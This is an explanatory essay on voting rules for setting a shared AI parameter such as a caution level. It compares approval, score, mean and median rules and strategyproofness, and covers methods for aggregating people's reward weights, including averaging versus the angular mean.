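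The list of options also affects the result if people judge each option against the others. Suppose each person approves the options that are closer to their favourite level than the average distance across the list. With levels 3, 4, 5 and 9, group D's average distance is 3.75. Level 5 is 4 away from their favourite, so they approve only level 9, and levels 4 and 5 tie with 65 approvals each. Adding level 1, which is nobody's favourite, raises group D's average distance to 4.6. They now approve level 5 as well, and it wins with approval from all hundred people.

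*Approval with Runoff* considers a majority vote between the two most approved options as a possible repair. At tolerance 1, this puts level 5 against level 4, and level 5 wins by 58 to 42. But the second round makes near-duplicates a problem again. If the list also contained an indistinguishable copy of level 4, level 4 and its copy would be the finalists and level 5 would be eliminated. *Approval with Runoff* proves that no rule of this kind can both be immune to clones and never elect an option that everyone ranks below the same other option.

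### Where people draw the line

Little research exists on how people choose their cut-off, according to *Approval with Runoff*. It cites a 2018 study by Van der Straeten and colleagues that compared several explanations. A model of strategic voting did well, except for candidates who ended up near the bottom. The assumption that people approve whatever is better than average did worst.

The cut-off matters because approval compares two options using only the people who approve one and not the other. At tolerance 1, level 4 beats level 5 by 65 to 43. The difference of 22 comes from group A, who approve level 4 but not level 5. Groups B and C approve both and group D approves neither, so the 58 people who prefer level 5 have no effect on this comparison. For the same reason, someone who approves every option has no effect on the result.

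Early critics saw this freedom as a flaw. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, quotes the political scientist Richard Niemi's complaint that approval voting "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". Brams and Fishburn had shown that voters should always approve their favourite and never their last choice, but this leaves open which of the options in between to approve.

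Laslier found a simple strategy for approval voting in large electorates. He assumes that every vote has a small chance of going unrecorded, so nobody can be sure of the totals. A single ballot matters only if two options are almost level. Any option other than the expected leader is more likely to be almost level with the leader than with any other option, and as the electorate grows, the chance of its other near-ties becomes negligible in comparison. The best strategy is therefore to approve every option one prefers to the expected leader, and also the leader if one prefers it to the expected runner-up. Laslier called this strategy the leader rule in a later version of the work, *The Leader Rule* (2009).

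Suppose a poll of the hundred people shows the result for tolerance 1, with level 4 leading and level 5 second. Under the Leader Rule, group A then approves levels 3 and 4, group B approves only 4, group C approves only 5, and group D approves 5 and 9. Level 5 wins with 58 marks, against 42 for level 4, 35 for level 9 and 22 for level 3. If people see this result and vote again, level 5 again gets 58 marks.

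This works because everyone now puts their cut-off between the two front-runners, so the contest between them becomes a head-to-head vote. Laslier proves that if such a process settles without ties, the winner is the majority-preferred option. *Classical electoral competition under approval voting* extends the result to parties that choose which policy to propose. If preferences are single-peaked on one scale and voters follow the Leader Rule, the only stable outcome is the policy that a majority prefers to every other.

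The process doesn't always settle down, though. Kloeckner (2020), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, constructs electorates in which each new poll changes people's ballots and the winners repeat in a cycle that never includes the majority-preferred option. In simulations, such cycles were rare under the plain Leader Rule but could exceed 15 per cent of cases when voters refused to approve options they disliked, whatever the polls showed. Kloeckner also proves that the cycles persist even if some voters don't update their ballots after each poll, as long as a large enough share do. A one-off consultation about an AI system would probably have no polls, so participants would have to guess which level was leading.

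Approval voting elects the majority-preferred option if and only if, for every rival, most of the people who approve just one of the two approve the majority-preferred option. This condition holds when people's preferred settings are distributed symmetrically around a single peak and everyone has the same tolerance, as long as the tolerance isn't so wide that options tie. It also holds in Laslier's equilibrium, and when there are only two options and everyone approves exactly one. It isn't guaranteed when the distribution is lopsided or divided, or when many people approve only their favourite.

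### Score ballots

On a score ballot, people grade every option and the highest total wins, so nobody has to choose a cut-off.

Suppose everyone scores each option as 10 minus its distance from their ideal point. In the caution example, level 5 wins with 796 points, ahead of level 4 with 780, level 3 with 724 and level 9 with 676. In general, the total is highest at the median. When an option moves a small step to the right, people to its right score it higher by that step and people to its left score it lower by the same amount, so the total rises until half of the people are on each side.

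If scores fall with the square of the distance, the total is highest at the mean. For n people it equals

constant − n × (x − mean)²

so only an option's distance from the mean matters. The mean ideal point of the hundred people is 5.76. Level 5 still wins on the original list because it is the closest to 5.76, but if level 6 joins the list, level 6 wins even though 65 people prefer level 5. People far from the result have more influence here, because each further step away costs them more than the last.

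Both results assume that a point on one person's ballot means the same as a point on another's. In practice, people may give their favourite on the list a 10 and their least favourite a 0. If everyone rescales their scores this way, level 5 wins the original vote with 653 points to level 4's 614. If the organisers then drop level 9, which came last, and everyone rescales to the shorter list, level 4 beats level 5.

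| Group | People | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 23 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 35 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total points** | | 220 | 600 | 580 |

Level 4 wins, although level 5 is now the first choice of 58 people. Levels 3 and 5 are each only one level from group B's ideal, but they are now the worst options listed for that group, so they score 0. For groups C and D, the same one-level step from level 5 to level 4 lowers the score by only 5. Level 5 would have kept its lead without rescaling, which gives extra weight to people for whom the listed options differ little.

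People who want as much influence as possible can go further and give only 10s and 0s. Their score ballot then works as an approval ballot, and they again have to decide where to put the cut-off.

The choice of grades may affect both how people vote and the result. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) studied the effects of negative grades and longer scales in an experiment held alongside the 2017 French presidential election (*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*).

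### How much worse approval can do

Honest scores that fall in proportion to distance elect the option with the smallest total distance to everyone. Pierczyński and Skowron use this total to measure how badly approval can go wrong when all voters have the same tolerance. Let p be the share of people who approve the option with the smallest total. Then the approval winner's total can be larger by at most these factors:

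| Share p who approve the best option | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| up to 1/4 | (1 − p) / p |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/2 or more | (2 − p) / (1 − p) |

So approval voting is safest when between a quarter and a half of the people approve the best option. If 90 per cent approve it, the limit is 11, because other options can then have just as many approvals while being much further away. These worst cases can all occur on a single scale, but they are extreme. In the caution example at tolerance 1, 43 per cent approve level 5, the best option, so the limit is 3. The total distance to the winner, level 4, is only 8 per cent larger than the total distance to level 5.

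A factor of 3 is also the best that any rule can guarantee from rankings alone. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) improves on this by combining approvals with other information. In its model, people approve every option within a chosen multiple of the distance to their favourite. With these approvals alone, the worst case gets worse as the number of voters grows. If the distances between the options are also known, the worst-case factor falls to about 1.83 for options on a single scale.

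Anshelevich and colleagues propose a rule for approval ballots that uses the distances between options. This is useful for graded settings, where the organisers know how far apart the levels are. For each option, the rule adds up the distances from that option to the nearest one each person approves, then elects the option with the smallest total. It guarantees a factor of about 2.41 even when the options don't lie on a single scale. If all hundred people in the caution example mark only their favourite, ordinary approval elects level 9, but this rule elects level 5 because it treats a mark for a nearby level, such as 4, as partial support for 5.

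### Trials with voters

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) tested several voting rules in the laboratory with 734 participants. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a scale from 0 to 20. Each participant received a position on the scale, with the same number of people at each, and could earn 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. Every group voted four times in a row under each rule it tried and saw the results after each vote.

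The candidate at 10 would have beaten every other candidate head to head. That candidate won 49 per cent of plurality elections, 54 per cent of two-round elections, 79 per cent of approval elections and none under instant-runoff voting (IRV). Under IRV, the two outer candidates' ballots transferred to the candidates at 6 and 14, which put both ahead of the candidate at 10, who was then eliminated.

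With people spread evenly over the scale, the candidates at 6, 10 and 14 would have tied if everyone had approved all candidates within the same distance of their own position, for any distance up to 6 points. The centre's success under approval therefore required either very tolerant voters or strategic ones. Blais and colleagues found that participants voted strategically under approval, whereas under IRV they mostly ranked the candidates honestly. Consistent with strategic voting, the centre lost five of the 12 approval elections held first or second in a series but won all 12 of the later ones, when participants had seen more results.

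The gap between approval and IRV is based on only 24 approval elections and 16 IRV elections, all with the same five positions. That arrangement is particularly bad for the centre under IRV, so the figure of zero is weak evidence of how often IRV fails elsewhere. Still, the result shows that approval can find a compromise where IRV can't.

Real elections are harder to interpret because nobody knows the voters' exact positions. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2014), in *Who's favored by evaluative voting?*, asked 2,340 people to grade the candidates during the 2012 French presidential election. Compared with the official two-round system, grading did more for candidates with broad support and less for those who aroused strong feelings. The researchers attribute this partly to voters being able to support several candidates at once, and partly to strategic voting under the two-round system.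 Lachat and Laslier (2024), in *Alternatives to plurality rule for single-winner elections*, write that researchers know surprisingly little about how often such rules would change the winner of an ordinary election.

### Equal approval as a test of neutrality

People can also use approval to judge a single AI answer. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that an AI system should by default answer a controversial question with the response that has the highest approval all sides can reach at the same time. He calls this maximum equal approval. People judge only whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, so they can approve of it without agreeing with it.

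In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose an answer in two steps. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one political side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

They tested this on 20 disputed American issues, such as abortion and gun control, with 7,434 participants. For each of 200 questions based on Reddit posts, they collected eight answers. Five were ordinary replies from different AI models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and one giving each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it.

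| Answer from GPT 5.4 | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The answer that gave both sides ranked as the most neutral on 60 per cent of the issues. On average, each side's approval of it was less than 10 points below their approval of an answer that simply agreed with them. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 points for conservatives on abortion. One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin".

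These figures are averages of grades, so the test was closer to a score ballot than to an approval ballot. "Agree" counted as 0.75 and the middle of the scale as 0.5, so an average of 0.68 indicates lukewarm agreement, not that 68 per cent of people approved. The results also depended on the wording of the statement. The main results use "I approve of this AI response", but when participants judged whether an answer was fair, balance lowered scores by at most 2 points on average.

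The standard also gives each side equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose groups A, B and C form one side in the caution example and group D the other, with scores of 10 minus the distance. If any value on the scale is possible, the two sides' average scores are equal at about level 6.5. This is a minority winner, because 65 people prefer level 5 to it. The result would be the same if group D had only five members. Stray considers this protection of minorities an advantage and justifies it by equal respect for the people who hold each view. Stray and colleagues note that each side's approval could instead be made proportional to its size.

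High approval from both sides may be harder to reach for a graded setting than for an answer, because an answer can give each side its own paragraph while a caution level has to be a single number.

Someone also has to decide which sides count. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. He warns that an adversary could exploit this by making a fringe position look more popular than it is.

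## Asking each person for a number: means, medians and rules between them

In the caution example, adding or removing a level can change the winner under most of the counting rules. The organisers can avoid using a list of levels by asking each person to name any value from 0 to 10. If the hundred people answer honestly, the mean of their answers is 5.76 and the median is 5.

As with score ballots, the median minimises the total distance to people's ideal points, and the mean minimises the total squared distance. Moving from the median of 5 to the mean of 5.76 raises the total distance from 204 to about 227 but lowers the squared total from 668 to 610.

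The median ignores how far away the losing side is. If group D wanted level 6 instead of 9, the median would still be 5, while the mean would fall to 4.71. Ignoring distance is unfair to group D if they suffer more at 5 than people who want 6 would, but it also means group D can't gain by overstating what they want.

The mean of 5.76 is a minority winner, because a majority (65 people) would rather have 5. By the median voter theorem, the median is never a minority winner if preferences are single-peaked.

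Some people consider it fair to use the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers, here 6, which minimises the largest distance between anyone's answer and the result. But the midpoint depends only on those two answers, so a single person switching to 0 would move it from 6 to 4.5.

### How exaggeration spreads under the mean

A member of group D who writes 10 instead of 9 raises the mean by only 0.01, but this moves the mean toward what they want and they lose nothing by doing it. If the whole group does it, the others have a reason to respond.

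| | A (22 people) | B (20) | C (23) | D (35) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.76 |
| D exaggerates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 6.11 |
| A and B respond | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.65 |
| C corrects | 0 | 0 | 6.52 | 10 | 5.00 |

The process stops there because groups A and B want less caution but can't go below 0, group D can't go above 10, and group C has exactly what it wants. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can get a better result by changing only their own answer.

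Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging always has exactly one equilibrium result. Everyone who wants more than that result reports the top of the scale, and everyone who wants less reports the bottom. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, add that if no two people have the same ideal point, at most one person reports a number between the two ends, and the result is that person's ideal point. Group C is in that position here.

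The size of the exaggeration follows from simple arithmetic. To bring the mean of n answers to their ideal point, a person has to report

n × ideal point − sum of everyone else's answers

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside it. With a hundred people, someone whose ideal point is just 0.1 above the average of the other answers needs to report 10 points above that average. The less influence each person has, the more they exaggerate, so a large public consultation is especially exposed.

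Li and colleagues point out that people can exaggerate without knowing each other's true wishes. If they take turns revising their answers, they only need to see the others' current answers. They also work out the case where people answer once, knowing only that every ideal point on the scale is equally likely. With a hundred people, anyone whose ideal point is below 4.95 reports 0, and anyone whose ideal point is above 5.05 reports 10.

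Discarding the most extreme answers before averaging, as skating competitions do with judges' marks, barely helps in the caution example. Without the ten lowest and ten highest answers, the honest mean is 5.70, and group D can still raise it to 6.01. Discarding 35 at each end stops group D from raising the mean by exaggerating, but groups A and B can then lower it from 4.77 to 3.83 by reporting 0. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) finds, both in theory and in experiments, that people keep exaggerating unless the rule discards nearly all the answers, which makes it close to a median.

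Trimming may still restrain cruder kinds of bias. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, compared 29,383 expert scores from competitions with and without trimming. In panels without it, experts gave their compatriots significantly higher scores.

### Why lying doesn't pay under the median

Group D can't raise the median by reporting 10, because they are above it already. They could lower it by reporting less than 5, but that would take it further from what they want. The same reasoning applies in reverse to groups A and B, and group C already has the result it wants. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, note that on a single scale, no set of people can coordinate their answers so that all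 of them do better.

If the number of people is even and the two middle answers differ, averaging those two means someone can gain by exaggerating. Two people who want 4 and 6 would get 5, but the second could get 6 by reporting 8. The organisers should decide in advance which of the two middle answers counts, for example always the lower one.

The existence of such a rule may seem surprising, given a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, a rule of this kind is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same person always gets their way.

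The theorem doesn't apply to the median because it covers only rules that must handle every possible ranking, and single-peaked preferences rule most rankings out. In the caution example, the trick that defeated head-to-head counting needed 24 people whose favourites were levels 3 and 4 to rank level 9 above level 5. They couldn't submit such a ranking if each person named only one number.

Under the median, nobody gains by misreporting, but honest reporting isn't the only stable outcome. If all hundred people reported 8, no one person could change the result, so nobody would have a reason to switch. In an experiment with 120 people, Puppe and Rollmann (2021), *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested whether such concerns matter. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean, and the others used the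 median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100.

Neither rule made people reliably honest. The result matched what honest answers would have produced in 39 of the 288 decisions under the median and in none of the 288 under the mean. Many people under the median gave untrue answers that did them no harm because they didn't affect the result. Still, people were more truthful under the median than under the mean, and the outcomes were better for the group as a whole. Because of the scaling step, one person in two of the four sets of preferences could have obtained their favourite division by misreporting, but no participant found out how.

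### Moulin's theorem: medians with fixed values

The ordinary median belongs to a larger family of rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask people only for their ideal points and treat everyone alike. He proved that such a rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences if and only if it takes the median of people's answers together with some values fixed in advance.

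As Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, there are n + 1 fixed values for n people. These can outvote everybody. With a hundred people and all 101 fixed values at level 6, the result is always 6. The rule is then strategyproof only because nobody's answer can change the result. Moulin therefore also asks for efficiency, meaning that a rule must never pick a setting if some other setting would suit everyone better. This reduces the number of fixed values to n − 1, or 99 here.

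Weymark also shows that every strategyproof and efficient rule for single-peaked preferences uses only people's ideal points. Organisers who insist on both properties would therefore be unable to use the extra information in full rankings.

The same rules can be described more naturally by how many people must want at least a given level before the setting can go that high. Fixed values sound odd, and Li and colleagues mention that defending imaginary voters to the public is politically unattractive. The required number of people is 100 minus the number of fixed values at or above the level. Here are four of the possibilities.

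| Fixed values | People who must want at least a level | Result in the caution example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at 0 and 49 at 10 | 51 for every level | 5 |
| 69 at 0 and 30 at 10 | 70 for every level | 4 |
| All 99 at 5 | 1 for levels up to 5, all 100 above that | 5 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 9.9 | 10 for level 1, 20 for level 2, up to 100 for level 10 | 5 |

The first row is the ordinary median. The second resembles a rule that the Iranian Oil Consortium adopted in 1954 to set the country's yearly output. The consortium set output at the highest level for which companies holding at least 70 per cent of the shares had voted for that much or more. A developer could use such a rule to make caution harder to raise, or reverse it to make caution harder to lower. The third row keeps the setting at 5 unless everyone's number is on the same side of 5.

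### Evenly spaced fixed values

The rule in the last row of the table produces a compromise where the median doesn't. Suppose 65 people want level 0 and 35 want level 10. The median is 0, the same as if the 35 had not voted. The mean is 3.5. With evenly spaced fixed values, a level of 3.5 needs 35 supporters and any higher level needs more, so the result is also 3.5.

The mean and the evenly spaced rule respond differently to exaggeration. Suppose the 35 want level 9 instead of 10. The mean is 3.15 if everyone reports honestly, but the 35 can raise it to 3.5 by reporting 10. The evenly spaced rule gives 3.5 whether they report 9 or 10, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

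In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues studied this rule as a way to divide money between two projects. They call a rule proportional if, whenever each person wants all the money for one project, each project's share of the money equals its share of supporters. They proved that the evenly spaced rule is the only continuous rule that treats people alike and is strategyproof and proportional. Aziz and colleagues showed that it is also the only strategyproof and proportional rule that chooses the value everyone names when they all agree, so equal treatment needn't be assumed.

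Aziz and colleagues proved that when everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them under the mean, the result is the same as the evenly spaced rule gives with honest answers. In the caution example, both give 5. An organiser who wants that result can therefore use the evenly spaced rule and get it from honest answers, without rewarding people who know how to exaggerate. Under the mean, if only group D exaggerates, the setting goes to 6.11 and the honest groups are worse off.

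The evenly spaced result always lies between the median and the midpoint of the scale. The hundred people's median happens to be at the midpoint, so the rule gives 5. Because the result depends on the midpoint, whoever chooses the ends of the scale has some power over it. If the organisers extend the scale to 20, although nobody wants more than 9, level 7 needs only 35 supporters. Group D alone has enough people, so the evenly spaced rule moves from 5 to 7. The mean also moves to 7 if people exaggerate, because group D can now report 20, but the median stays at 5.

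Renault and Trannoy discuss limiting the answers people can give as a remedy for exaggeration. Spanish taxpayers, for example, could direct part of their income tax to the Catholic Church, but only up to a few per cent. If the caution scale runs to 20 but nobody may report more than 10, the mean again ends up at 5 when people exaggerate.

The evenly spaced rule can also differ from the mean of people's honest answers. If 50 people want 0 and 50 want 5, the mean is 2.5 but the rule gives 5, a difference of a quarter of the scale. According to *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022), no strategyproof rule has a smaller worst-case difference from that mean.

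### The median or a proportional compromise

Moulin concluded that it makes little sense to object to the median "or one of its variants" when preferences are single-peaked. Those variants include the evenly spaced rule, so strategyproofness can't determine whether the divided population should get 0 or 3.5, and the choice depends on what people think they owe a minority.

A defender of the median can say that 65 people prefer 0 to 3.5, so 3.5 is a minority winner. Total distance is also higher at 3.5 (455 points) than at 0 (350 points). Anyone who counts each point of distance equally, no matter whose it is, should prefer the median.

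One argument for compromise is that the median can change abruptly. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, 100 people want all the money to go to one project and 99 want it all to go to another, and the median gives everything to the first. In the divided version of the caution example, if 16 of the 65 change sides, the median jumps from 0 to 10, while the evenly spaced rule moves from 3.5 to 5.1.

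Renault and Trannoy also worry about what a permanently outvoted minority might do, and mention political violence and attempts at secession. They found that people on one side of the median gain from averaging, even when everyone votes strategically, if their share of the population exceeds the median's position on the scale. The 35 people in the divided population meet this condition because the median is at zero. Group D doesn't meet it on the original scale, where the median is halfway up, and gains nothing.

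Aziz and colleagues show that the evenly spaced rule limits how far the result can be from the ideal point shared by a group of people. The distance, as a fraction of the scale, is at most the fraction of people outside the group. Thirty-five people out of a hundred can therefore be at most 6.5 points from what they want, and 65 people at most 3.5. In the divided population, both groups are exactly at their limit. The median does not guarantee the 35 people any such limit.

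Whether compromise also makes people better off on average depends on how dissatisfaction grows with distance from a person's ideal point. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that the evenly spaced rule is the best strategyproof rule on average if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance and ideal points are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. In the divided population, the squared distances add up to 2,275 at level 3.5 and 3,500 at level 0. This is an argument for compromise if people mind a setting ten points off more than twice as much as one five points off.

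Much of this literature is about budgets, though, where a minority with 35 per cent of the money can run its own school. A shared caution level can't be divided like that, so the 35 people get only a slightly stricter system that everybody has to use. Proportionality alone therefore seems too weak a reason to override a majority on such a setting, and the case for doing so depends on how badly the minority fares at the median.

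### Finding the median by voting "higher or lower"

People may find it hard to choose between a caution level of 4 and 5. They can more easily try a system and say whether it should be more or less cautious. Repeated votes of this kind also lead to the median.

The organisers might start at level 8, where 65 people vote "lower" and 35 vote "higher". They try 4 next. Groups C and D, 58 people in all, vote "higher", so the answer lies between 4 and 8. At 6, the same 65 people vote "lower". At 5, 42 people vote "lower", 35 vote "higher" and 23 are content. Neither direction has a majority, so the search ends. Each vote roughly halves the remaining range, so seven votes are enough for a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1.

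If everyone else answers honestly, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. A false vote matters only when it changes the majority, and then it moves the search away from what that person wants. The organisers could also find the evenly spaced result this way, by requiring 40 votes for level 4 or higher, 60 for level 6 or higher, and so on.

The method fails if people dislike the middle of the scale and the organisers move in small steps. Suppose 60 people like level 0 best, 40 like level 10 best, and all 100 like the middle least. At level 8, everyone prefers 9 because it is further from the middle, and at 9 everyone prefers 10 for the same reason. The search ends at 10 with unanimous support at every step, although 60 people would rather have 0.

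### Preferences with two peaks

Such preferences also undermine the median. Suppose group D still likes level 9 best but would rather have hardly any caution than a moderate amount, so that they rank the levels 9, 3, 4, 5. The median of the honest answers is still 5, but 77 people now prefer level 3 to it. Group D can also gain by falsely reporting 3, which lowers the median to 3, a level they prefer to 5.

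Majority cycles can also return. Three equal groups produce one if they rank the levels 3, 5, 9; 5, 9, 3; and 9, 3, 5, even though only the last ranking isn't single-peaked.

Two peaks can arise even when people care only about distance. *Facility Location Games with Scaling Effects* (2024) studies cases in which the chosen point also affects how much a given distance matters. For example, a person's dissatisfaction might be the distance between their ideal caution level and the chosen one, multiplied by one plus the chosen level. Someone with an ideal level of 8 then has a dissatisfaction of 20 at level 4 but only 8 at level 0, so they prefer level 0 even though it is further from their ideal. In this model, the median is no longer strategyproof, and the only rule in Moulin's family that remains strategyproof is one that always picks the same point, whatever people say.

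It would therefore be sensible to check for two peaks before relying on a median. The organisers could ask a sample of people to compare a few pairs of settings, including some on the far side of their ideal point.

### Several settings at once

When people vote on caution and bluntness together, majority votes can form a cycle in which each option loses to another, even when everyone prefers the option closest to their ideal. For example, suppose three groups of equal size each rank three packages by straight-line distance from the group's ideal. Package X has caution 0 and bluntness 3, Y has caution 6 and bluntness 0, and Z has caution 3 and bluntness 6.

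| Group | Ideal caution | Ideal bluntness | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | Y, Z, X |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | Z, X, Y |

Two of the three groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. Z wins if X faces Y first, because X beats Y and then loses to Z, while X wins if Y faces Z first, because Y beats Z and then loses to X.

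The organisers can avoid the cycle by taking the median of each setting separately. Two groups want caution 0 and two want bluntness 0, so the result is 0 on both scales, which is group 1's ideal. But groups 2 and 3 would both prefer 4.5 on both scales, because it is about 6.4 points from their ideals instead of 9. Separate medians can produce a result that a majority likes less than an alternative, even when the preferences on each scale are single-peaked.

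Separate medians do remain strategyproof here, because the caution level each group wants doesn't depend on how blunt the system is. But preferences over two settings can be linked. Someone might accept frequent refusals from a polite system but not from a rude one. Aziz and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Border and Jordan that, when preferences can be linked in this way, no rule can be strategyproof, treat everyone alike and follow people's wishes when they all agree, all at once. Reward weights are linked in another way, because they usually have to add up to one, and separate medians may not.

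## Combining people's reward weights

A person voting on a caution level gives one number, but a person describing what an AI system should value has to give several, one weight for each feature of its outputs. Developers who collect these lists of reward weights usually average them. A group that makes up 30 per cent of the people has 30 per cent of the weight in an average of single numbers, but an average of lists can almost completely fail to reflect that group's preferences.

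### Scores and angles

In a linear reward model, each feature of an output is a number, each person has a weight for every feature, and the score is the weighted sum:

score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

A person prefers the output with the higher score, and a negative weight means they want less of that feature.

Suppose a chatbot's replies differ in bluntness and brevity, and 100 people have preferences about them. Seventy want bluntness and don't care about length, so their weights are 1 for bluntness and 0 for brevity. The other thirty dislike bluntness and slightly prefer short replies, so their weights are −0.98 for bluntness and 0.17 for brevity.

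The model can't represent preferences in which the value of one feature depends on another, because each feature adds the same amount to the score whatever the others are.

Doubling all of a person's weights doubles their scores but changes none of their rankings, so only the proportions between the weights matter. We can draw each person's weights as an arrow of length 1, with bluntness along one axis and brevity along the other. People whose arrows point the same way rank all replies alike, and people with opposite arrows disagree about every pair of replies. The two groups' arrows are 170° apart.

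The angle also determines how often two people agree. Subtracting the features of one reply from those of another gives a third arrow, and a person prefers the first-mentioned reply if this arrow lies more than 90° from their own. Two people disagree when it falls into one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between them. If it is equally likely to point in any direction, then

agreement = 1 − angle / 180

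The two groups therefore agree on about 6 per cent of pairs.

### Why averaging is the default

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from the Moral Machine, a website where people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million comparisons between two outcomes of an accident. The method learns a list of weights for each person, averages the lists into one model, and applies a voting rule to the options in each new dilemma.

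Averaging people's reward weights is well justified because the averaged weights give every output the average of people's own scores. This makes it score voting on every possible output, with each person's ballot computed from their weights. Each person's weight vector must first be scaled to the same length, because otherwise someone could double their influence by doubling all their weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that once a single model represents everyone, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Plurality, Borda and several head-to-head methods all accept the option with the highest typical score, whereas in the caution example they elected levels 9, 4 and 5. The rules agree under a single model because it averages people's opinions into one shared score and treats their differences as random variation, which removes any separate groups before the vote.

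### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how that averaging treats a minority. They assumed that people split into a majority and a minority, that everyone within a group has the same weights, and that the difference between two paired options is equally likely to point in any direction. They asked how often the minority's preferred option wins on contested pairs, where the two groups disagree.

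Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of these pairs, and its share shrinks as the groups move apart. The extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* gives a simple formula: divide the angle between the majority and the average by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30 per cent, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Angle from majority to average | Contested pairs the minority wins |
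|---|---|---|
| 60° | 17° | 28% |
| 90° | 23° | 26% |
| 120° | 25° | 21% |
| 150° | 19° | 13% |
| 170° | 7° | 4% |
| 180° | 0° | 0% |

When the two groups' preferences are nearly opposite, the minority's weight vector mostly cancels part of the majority's. The average is shorter but points in almost the same direction as the majority's vector, and its length doesn't affect the rankings.

Most of the harm from averaging people's reward weights occurs when their lists of weights are more than 90° apart. If everyone wants both more helpfulness and more harmlessness, and they disagree only about how much each matters, no two lists are that far apart, and a 30 per cent minority loses about four percentage points at most. Larger losses occur only when people want opposite things, as they might with bluntness or jokes.

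Feffer and colleagues also let the groups misreport their weights. On a single scale, people pull the mean towards them by exaggerating, but with these arrows a minority far from the majority does better by understating its disagreement. If the seventy are honest, the thirty have the most effect by reporting an arrow 115° from the seventy's instead of 170°. This moves the average from 7° to 25° from the seventy's arrow, and the thirty then agree with the average on 20 per cent of pairs instead of 10.

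However, the majority can always undo this by choosing a report that makes the average point exactly where it wants, whatever the minority reports. If the groups reach a Nash equilibrium, the majority therefore wins every contested pair. For example, if the groups are 120° apart, the minority reports an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority reports one 25° to the other side. The sideways parts of the two reports cancel out, so the average points in the majority's true direction.

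When the groups are 170° apart, there is no equilibrium unless they randomise. Once the majority has shifted 25° to one side, the shorter way round to the minority's arrow is on that same side, so the minority starts pulling in that direction. The majority then has to switch too, and the cycle repeats. For a 30 per cent minority, this happens whenever the groups are more than about 155° apart.

Taking the median of each weight separately doesn't help the minority, because with two groups every median is the majority's weight. Another option is to draw one person at random and use their weights for everyone. Feffer and colleagues note that this gives nobody a reason to lie about their weights and gives the minority a chance of being drawn in proportion to its size, but that economists have objected to leaving so much to luck. The objection seems strong for a model that a company trains once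 and releases to everybody.

### Averaging angles

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to give minorities their share with a single fixed list and no lottery. It uses the angular mean, which is the direction with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's arrows, whereas the ordinary (arithmetic) mean points in the direction with the smallest total squared distance to the arrows' tips.

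Distant people affect the two very differently. The squared distance between the tips of two arrows is 2 − 2 × cos(angle), which barely grows as the angle nears 180°. It grows by 0.35 from 85° to 95° but by only 0.09 from 160° to 170°, so turning the arithmetic mean towards people who are almost opposite reduces its squared distance from them only slightly. The squared angle grows by 1,800 square degrees from 85° to 95° and by 3,300 from 160° to 170°.

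In the chatbot example, if x is the angle between the result and the majority, the angular mean minimises

0.7 × x² + 0.3 × (170 − x)²

The minimum is at x = 0.3 × 170 = 51°.

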